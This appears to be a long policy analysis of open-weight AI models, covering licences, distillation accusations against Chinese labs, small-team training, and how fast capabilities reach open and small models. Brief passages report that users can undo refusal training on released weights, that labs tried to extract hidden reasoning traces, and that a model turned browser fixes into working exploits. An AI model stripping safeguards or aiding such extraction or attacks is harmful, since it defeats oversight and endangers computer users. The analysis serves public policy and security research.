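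Use policies also create uncertainty. The head-scan model started from Gemma 3, and the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 allow Google to restrict use remotely. Google probably couldn't switch off a copy on a hospital's own computer, but the hospital's lawyers may not like the clause. Google has dropped the clause for Gemma 4, and the hospital could move to that model by repeating the training run, which took under two hours.

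Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these conditions, and that the branding rules have largely failed to stick.

### Companies that changed their minds

Licences govern only models that are already out, and releasing the next one is a business decision that companies have often reversed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Epoch AI recounts that Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open-weight Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and then reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed. In April 2026 Meta said it would "eventually" offer open versions. By October Muse Spark Open was out, with a revenue limit, a branding rule and a use policy.

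Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, and Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Zhipu still publishes its weights, but it replaced the MIT licence it used for GLM-5.2 in June with its own conditions for GLM-5.3 in August.

The most worrying case for small teams is Alibaba, which Epoch AI said in April was showing signs of moving further towards closed releases. Alibaba could still keep its largest model for paying customers and go on giving away the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, which compete with little that it sells. Small teams would then still have their starting models but would lose a possible teacher model.

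### The accusations over distillation

Several Chinese companies that supply open weights have been accused of training on the outputs of American closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What the requests targeted |
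|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against marking schemes, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

GPT-OSS-20B served as the grader in QED-Nano's training. Grading supplies rewards for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate, so these counts include at least two ways of using a stronger model.

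Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical traces in the requests and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. The post describes this evidence but includes no logs that an outsider could check. The counts also don't show what the companies did with the replies or how much their models improved.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two senators in June that actors linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The conversations it described in June could not have shaped Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or the first Qwen3.5 models, which Alibaba had already released.

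#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post at length, but the quoted passages contain no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days before the post that the government could impose sanctions if proof emerged.

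The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry said that the claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. As reported, Moonshot denied that distillation produced the gains but did not deny using Claude's outputs.

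The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, made the same argument. Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and he thought two weeks was far too short to collect that much data, train a model and release it.

Hancock's argument works well against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, because nobody pre-trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks. It works less well against the idea that Fable made a smaller contribution, because fine-tuning on a modest set of traces can take minutes or hours, as *s1* showed, and a company can do it just before release. Some people also seem to have had Fable before July, since eWeek mentions a restriction on its use that began on 12 June. The public evidence supports only the possibility that Moonshot used Fable late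 in K3's training.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times in November, gives the most direct account of distillation at Moonshot. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company down, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If this is right, Moonshot does distil American models and considers it worth the trouble. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

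### How much does the copying matter?

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into its small students, and 1/360 of the text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3. Lambert thinks that much text could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

He is much more sceptical that distillation explains Chinese progress in general. In remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE, he says its effect has been shrinking as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. He argues that nobody has caught up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs, as everybody could if imitation were enough.

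K3 had been out for about a week when Lambert said this, so nobody had had time to try it with that model. His point is stronger for GLM, which had been available much longer. But it applies only to supervised fine-tuning. A company that uses Claude to mark answers or invent practice tasks is improving its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic alleges both. Lambert also has a stake in the debate. He helped build the fully open Olmo models, and his newsletter signed an open letter defending open weights.

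Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a gap in computation several-fold but probably not tenfold, which is consistent with both views. It also warns that distilled models may do unusually well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind, which would make distillation look more effective than it is. It agrees with Lambert that broad reasoning ability takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company has to set up for itself.

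One source in the November report said that better safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late, which suggests that copying still mattered in late 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing access to American outputs affects post-training and so delays the smaller releases between flagships, while pre-training a new flagship depends on computing power. This seems plausible, though GLM-5.5 is itself a flagship.

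These estimates are all rough. Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same large model twice, once with the closed model's outputs and once without, and no company has published such a comparison.

### What the large developers can do

Developers of closed models have several ways to make copying harder. The mildest is to hide the reasoning trace. Experiments by Allouah and colleagues showed that a student model still learns from summaries, though less than from full traces. Full traces must be very useful to imitators, because Anthropic and OpenAI both report attempts to recover hidden reasoning and link those attempts to Moonshot or people associated with it.

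Contract terms are another risk. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. A labelling tool for head scans hardly competes with GPT-4o, but a general reasoning model might. Such terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country that denies breaking them, but much easier to enforce against an open project in the same country that names the model it learned from in its paper and publishes the training examples. The rules may therefore restrain open teams, which nobody accuses of espionage, more than the companies that prompted the rules.

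Customer checks could have a similar effect. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and many small teams belong to one of those groups. Its detection systems look for huge numbers of similar requests, whereas the head-scan project needed GPT-4o to label only 2,000 reports. Verification should therefore affect a small team with a permitted purpose more than detection does.

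Restricting a model's release is the most effective measure, because nobody can train on outputs they never see. It is also the most expensive, because the developer loses customers. Interconnected, a blog about Chinese technology, predicts that even permanently losing closed models as teachers would set some Chinese laboratories back only temporarily. The blog expects independent laboratories such as Moonshot to suffer most, because large companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

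Small teams can legally get around all of these measures by using open-weight models and training on their output. Even Thinking Machines, a well-funded company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early fine-tuning data for Inkling. The investment firm Sequoia, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, points out that the company could lawfully learn from a Chinese model, while using GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their terms. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects more teams to do this now that the best open models are so strong, and suspects that these models may also be easier to distil.

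If the accusations against Moonshot are true, though, this route still depends on closed models. Claude's outputs would have helped train Kimi, whose outputs then helped train Inkling. Better safeguards at Anthropic would slowly make the open teacher models weaker too, by an unknown amount.

#### The open letter of July 2026

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

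The signatories ask the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. They call distillation a widely used technique and want policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which they would address through targeted legal and commercial rules. They don't say how to tell the two apart. Training a specialist model on a few thousand GPT-4o answers could count as either, depending on whether breaking a provider's terms is considered unlawful.

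Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more valuable, so their support is not surprising. OpenAI's signature is more interesting because the company has accused people linked to Moonshot of the practice that the letter distinguishes from legitimate distillation. Kratsios draws much the same distinction and has called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the government could use the distinction to act against particular Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

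If Alibaba were sanctioned, American teams would still have their copies of Qwen, but a university or hospital might no longer feel free to build on the next version.

#### Limits on computing power

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may matter more than anything done about distillation. It requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. QED-Nano's reinforcement learning used 96 of them, so even a Chinese group could train a similar specialist model while staying well below the threshold. The rule instead affects the companies that make the starting models.

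According to the sources in the November report, Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, says that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and he calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can't, small teams everywhere may have to wait longer for better free models. However, small models take far less computation than a flagship and would be the last Alibaba had to give up.

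### Doing without the large laboratories

Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, has come closest of any small organisation to making the starting model itself. In late 2025 it pre-trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, and the whole project cost about $20 million. The company then trained the model to reason and released it under Apache 2.0, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

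Trinity's training run took about $1.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. That is only one and a half times what Alibaba used to pre-train the 4-billion-parameter model behind QED-Nano, because Trinity uses so few of its parameters at a time and was trained on half as much text. The run's 1.6 million chip-hours are about 176 times what QED-Nano's reinforcement learning took. If the $20 million paid only for those chip-hours, each would have cost over $12, so the sum presumably covers much more than chips.

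Arcee's own scores put the model close to Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, on one agent test but well behind it on knowledge tests.

| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 83.4 | 89.1 |

Much smaller models also come closer to the frontier on practised skills than on knowledge. Trinity trails models from Anthropic and OpenAI on many leading benchmarks, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Arcee's second round of training was shorter than planned because its time on the chips was limited, so $20 million may be enough to train a better model than Trinity.

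Trinity also depends on other AI models, which generated more than 8 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens, mostly by rewording web pages. One partner company prepared the data and another supplied the chips.

The project was also risky, because Arcee had raised about $50 million in total and a failed run would have used up much of it. Trinity has 256 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only four of them. In early runs, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The usual remedy adjusts an overloaded expert by the same amount however overloaded it is, which made the load swing back and forth. Arcee replaced it with corrections that grow with the imbalance and change smoothly over time. A large laboratory could have tested each change separately, but Arcee had so little time that it introduced five other fixes at once, and nobody can say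 how much each contributed.

Other companies may find it hard to follow Arcee. Joe Floyd, an early investor in the company, says other investors repeatedly turned it down because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia is now among the largest backers of American open-weight companies, including Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines. The supply of free models therefore also depends on Nvidia, though Nvidia profits when more people train and run them.

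#### Olmo 3 and Marin

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, teams that build on them would keep the last set of weights but couldn't retrace how Alibaba made them. Fully open models, such as Olmo 3 from Ai2 and Marin from the Marin community and Open Athena, also come with their data and code. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the training, retrain without a source that turned out to contain test problems, or continue from an earlier stage.

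Neither can replace a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI's evidence that Olmo 3 is efficient comes only from comparisons with other models of its size, and small models tend to fall behind on questions that need a lot of knowledge, as the models distilled from R1 did.

Olmo 3 was also trained to reason partly on examples from the OpenThoughts project, whose experiments had found Alibaba's QwQ-32B to be the best teacher model. The data are public, so nobody can withdraw them, and Ai2 can show exactly what it used. But for the next version, Ai2 will need new examples from a stronger model or much more reinforcement learning of its own.

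If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu stopped releasing weights tomorrow, small teams would therefore still have good specialist models. They could keep training Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and Trinity for new tasks, and use Kimi K3 as a teacher if they could rent the machines to run it. On tasks where today's models are already good enough, they might hardly notice the change for a year or two. On tasks where frontier models are still improving, they would fall behind with each new closed model unless someone funded several more companies like Arcee.

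## How fast capabilities spread

Some companies still release their models' weights for now, so the main concern for everyone else is how long they have to wait for new skills. A new skill usually appears first in a closed model, then in an open-weight model, often one that few people have the hardware to run. Later, a small team may train the skill into a model that fits on a single graphics card. Researchers have often measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but seldom how much longer a skill takes to reach a model that small.

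### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reached a similar level, on 20 January 2025. On the day of R1's release, the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the first closed model as good as R1 came out, was 130 days. The forward-looking lag is how long a closed model's abilities will stay closed, so nobody could measure it for o1-preview until R1 came out in January.

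The two lags are equal for any pair of models, but only the backward-looking one can be measured now. The newest closed models have no open equal yet, so nobody can say how long they will stay ahead. Averaging over only the closed models that open models have already matched would also leave out those taking longest to match. Published figures are therefore mostly backward-looking, which suits a hospital choosing a model today. A government that wants to know when a dangerous skill will become public needs the forward-looking lag, and can only assume that it will resemble past ones.

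The backward-looking lag also grows between releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

### What the measurements say

Most measurements of the lag between closed and open-weight models use general ability, but some cover a single field. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well models can attack simulated computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches each leading open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, and compares their release dates. Mozilla estimated a lag from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that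 the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Measure | Date | Rule for catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | Closed model not clearly better, averaged over every day since January | 4 months |
| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | Same score as a closed model | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |
| 17 separate benchmarks | 2026 | First open model past each score level | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
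| Time horizons, Mozilla | September 2026 | Same length of task, from fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | Similar performance | 4–7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | Same level as the closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | Trend in scores | About 7 months |

These figures are all between two and ten months. None of them measures a small team, because the top open models on these tests come from companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

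### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from how the analysts treat near-ties. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so each score is an estimate. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and recalculates the index. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can pass. Epoch AI says the average lag grows from four months to six if the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

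The gap in points suggests that the six-month estimate is more accurate. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

The average lag over every day is also higher than the lag on release day. If a model is 64 days behind at release and the next leading open model arrives 60 days later, the lag grows to 124 days and averages 94. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag was also unusually short. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

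The choice of tests probably matters most. The row for 17 benchmarks comes from an analysis that measures the time between a closed model first passing a score, such as 40 or 45 per cent, and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more directly for public benchmarks, or filter test questions out of their training data less carefully. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also widened after the index moved towards private tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

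The private tests may exaggerate the gap, though. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models on another company's servers, where a faulty installation can lower the score without anyone noticing. Some makers of closed models have also had access to questions in supposedly private sets. Eight to ten months could therefore be too long an estimate of the lag, but the lag on public tests is not a safer estimate for unfamiliar work.

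The gap between open and closed models varies by skill. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these long tests and can't tell whether the model lacks the technical skill or loses track of a long plan.

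Mozilla also reports that Kimi K3 was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. In professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that made the models. A single average lag hides such differences, which is one reason *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) advises against averaging across tests at all.

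#### Is the lag shrinking?

The evidence conflicts on whether open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its later figure is shorter, at 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a widening gap when it tested DeepSeek V4. But CAISI compared American with Chinese models, which is a slightly different question.

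In February 2026, Lambert thought the gap between open and frontier models was holding steady at about six months, and he expected it to be six to nine months in future. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Interconnects AI's *Kimi K3* suggested a gap of three to five months. Because one strong release can change the estimate that much, a change of a month or two in either direction means little.

Mozilla's trend lines probably include too few open models to support extrapolation. They show open models' time horizons doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which none of the other measurements suggests. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just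 4 months behind*.

### From released weights to a machine that can run them

The lags above are for the largest open models run at full quality. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format, so just loading it would take 49 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Mozilla's example installation uses at least 64 accelerator chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concludes that most people who have the weights cannot run them.

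Smaller open models are considerably less capable than larger ones. On 1 September 2026, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, 10 points below the top score. The best that fitted on one chip scored 40, which was 23 points below the top. The best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by about three points.

The best estimate of how long frontier capabilities take to reach a single chip dates from August 2025. Epoch AI found that models running on one gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to the Longterm Wiki, the gap was 6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7 on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and 12 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The 12-month figure may be the most realistic. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular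 benchmarks, which helps less when users ask their own questions.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* partly updates Epoch AI's study with results from a more expensive machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best open model the laptop could run scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 33 in October 2025. By May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with less than a quarter of the October model's parameters. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural zero, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The scores do show that models running on fixed hardware have kept improving since Epoch AI's study.

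People without such hardware can rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. Renting 64 chips at $2 an hour each costs $128 an hour, which is too much for a hobby but not for a determined organisation. Paying for a hosted copy is far cheaper, but the host can see requests and refuse them. Ordinary users therefore get access to the model's abilities before they can use them unobserved.

### The spread of one skill

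Olympiad proofs provide the clearest timeline of a capability spreading from closed models to small ones. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 in November, and the small model QED-Nano followed in April 2026.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
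|---|---|---|---|
| System | Closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | DeepSeekMath-V2 | QED-Nano |
| Parameters | Undisclosed | 685 billion | 4 billion |
| Memory for the weights | Undisclosed | About 700 GB | 8 GB |
| IMO 2025 score, of 42 | 35 | 35 | 14 |

The open-weight result came four months after the closed one, which matches the general lags well. The small model, QED-Nano, followed five months later but wasn't as skilled. It nearly tied with Gemini 3 Pro on an easier benchmark, but its fourteen points are far below a gold medal. Depending on the standard of proof-writing, this skill either took nine months to reach a model that can run on a graphics card or still hadn't reached one by April.

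For anyone with a suitable server, the important change came in November, when they became able to write gold-medal proofs without a company's permission. QED-Nano reduced the memory needed for the weights from about 700 gigabytes to 8 and gave other teams a published recipe, but it wrote weaker proofs and is of little use outside mathematics. The same is broadly true of the specialist models for radiology reports and code. The Emory team's model labelled radiology reports for a fifteenth of GPT-4o's price and kept the reports inside the hospital, but models that could read such reports had been on sale since 2024.

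Small teams mostly make an existing skill cheaper, more private or easier to run, and are seldom the first to make it public. TRM's method of solving puzzles and the Muon optimiser are exceptions in that they came from outside the large laboratories, but neither copied a skill that only a frontier model had.

#### AlphaFold 2

Biologists once had to determine the shapes of proteins by slow experiments. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted them far more accurately than any rival in an international contest. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington used that outline to help build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published a preprint in June 2021. RoseTTAFold's accuracy came close to AlphaFold 2's.

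RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy about six and a half months after the 2020 CASP14 protein-structure prediction contest, with no released weights to start from. DeepMind published its own code in July 2021, on the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared in a journal. A full reproduction took longer, even with DeepMind's published method to follow. OpenFold, an academic project that retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched its accuracy, reported its results in November 2022, two years after the contest.

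Academics could match frontier AI at predicting protein structures because the task was narrow, biologists had been collecting structures in a public database since 1971, and training took far less computation than a large language model needs. Where these conditions hold, withholding the weights delays imitators by months rather than years, and knowing that a method works may already give them much of the help they need. The conditions don't hold for general language models, which is why so few small teams try to build one from scratch.

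### Wider access and a higher frontier

More efficient training lowers the cost of reaching a given capability (the access effect) and improves the performance a developer can get from a given budget (the performance effect). Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish these effects in their 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Because of both effects, they expect leading developers to keep discovering new capabilities first and everyone else to reach them later.

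A simple calculation shows how much later. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a team with $1/f$ of the leader's computation reaches the leader's present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln f}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

provided its own budget stays the same. MIRI's estimate that the computation needed for a given score falls 60-fold a year makes the wait 7 months for a company with a tenth of the leader's computation, and 27 months for a university group with a ten-thousandth. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, they wait about 2 and 8 years. In every case the leader, who has had the same improvements, still has 10 or 10,000 times as much effective computation as they do.

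The companies that make open-weight models catch up faster than this. With roughly a tenth of the frontier's computation, they trail by about four to six months on general indexes, less than even the fastest rate of improvement would predict. Growth in their own budgets, copied ideas and distillation can all shorten the lag, but the lag alone doesn't show how much each contributes. QED-Nano's nine months is also much less than 27. Its makers could move that quickly because they started from Alibaba's weights and DeepSeek's proofs, and aimed for only one skill at a lower standard.

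Prices show the access effect more directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Mozilla's figures imply a slower decline of about threefold a year, as the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase by a maker of open models in Mozilla's data.

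#### Three cycles of catching up

The lag data also contain some evidence for the performance effect, though the newsletter SemiAnalysis emphasizes something else. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on the benchmarks of its time. Each era begins when a frontier laboratory introduces a new kind of model. Others work out how the laboratory made it, and open models eventually match it. The time they take to do so has roughly halved with each era.

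The last column below divides the wait by the average time between releases of frontier models, which Cloutier and colleagues also report.

| Era | Opening model | First open match | Wait | Time between frontier releases | Releases during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
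| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Open models now match a given frontier model much sooner than they used to. But the frontier laboratories also release models more often, so they still put out two or three before an open model matches the first. For example, by the time Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect this pattern.

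Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the choice of models affects the result. If the era of agents begins with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the chosen tests, the wait is six months, so it is no longer half the previous wait. The choice of tests also matters, as the reasoning era shows. Raschka counts the original R1 as level with o1-preview after 130 days, while Cloutier and colleagues put it 12 points behind and don't count a match until the May version. They also write that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

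### Dangerous skills

For most skills, it is good that others can have them a few months later at a lower price. The same speed is a problem for skills that a few people could use to harm many, such as breaking into other people's computers. Pilz, Heim and Brown see an advantage in that the most dangerous abilities should appear first in a handful of companies that governments can watch.

#### Months to prepare

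A developer that keeps a model closed can check who its customers are, monitor their requests, block some of them and withdraw the model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, which is similar to Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months.

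Lags measured from public release leave out the months between the end of training and release, so the lag may be somewhat longer for people with early access. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it publicly released Fable 114 days later. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

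But all these figures describe the past. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The lag might be longer or shorter than the usual four months, so it would be safer for defenders to plan for the shortest lag on record than for the average.

#### No recall

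The time to prepare for a capability ends permanently once the weights of a model that has it are released, because anyone can copy them, pass them on and run them where nobody is watching. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often undo that training. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of open models.

Cost offers little protection either. In AISI's tests, running a model through a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, an open-source browser whose fixes are public, into working attacks before the fixed version reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Shortening the time between writing a fix and delivering it helps protect users, whichever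 model the attacker uses.

Some skills spread from large open models to small ones faster than others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt in seconds, as it can for much software work. If checking an attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, nobody can run it a hundred thousand times. Skills that require a lot of knowledge also fit poorly into small models. Some dangerous skills may therefore spread more slowly than the ability to write Olympiad proofs did, but software security is more like Olympiad proofs in these respects than most dangerous skills are.

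#### Rules based on training computation

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need supervision, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The table gives the training computation of several models, using mostly Epoch AI's figures, and their scores on Epoch AI's index.

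| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $6.6\times10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $4.2\times10^{24}$ | 146.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.9\times10^{24}$ | 140.8 |
| QED-Nano, including its starting model | About $9\times10^{23}$ | – |

Six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it using about an eleventh of the training compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 also stayed below the threshold. The same will happen with any fixed compute threshold because of the access effect, in which each year's improvements let smaller training runs reach a given ability.

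The European Commission's guidance suggests that someone who modifies a model should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A small team could train a very capable specialist model with far less. QED-Nano's reinforcement learning, for example, took 9,216 chip-hours. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed throughout, that would come to $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, or 4 per cent of what Alibaba used to pre-train the starting model.

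Such a threshold is still useful for identifying the companies likely to discover a dangerous skill first, but it is a poor way to find everyone who has the skill a year later. A threshold low enough to include QED-Nano would also include many harmless projects. The Commission can also designate smaller models as risky.

Small teams start from large open models, so testing those models before release would address an earlier step in the spread of capabilities. A realistic test has to include further training, because users will train the models themselves. Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and computer security to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. Even a test like this can miss methods developed later. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Thinking months before anyone had the proofs and the scaffold that nearly tripled its score on IMO-ProofBench.

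Current US policy mostly doesn't cover this step. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Controls outside AI, such as checks on who can buy dangerous materials, apply whichever model someone has used.

### Reasons for less concern

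The leaders may soon widen their lead. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The formula above suggests that if the leaders' advantage in computation doubles each year, the lag grows by about 2 months a year when efficiency improves 60-fold annually, and by about 8 months when it improves threefold. American limits on Chinese companies' overseas computing power would also lengthen the lag.

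It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. CAISI's comparison and the private benchmarks suggest it is, while AISI's measurements suggest it is shrinking. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Lambert thinks open models have stayed much closer to closed ones than the difference in resources would suggest. A longer lag would give defenders more time but wouldn't stop the spread, because skills that have already reached open-weight models would remain available.

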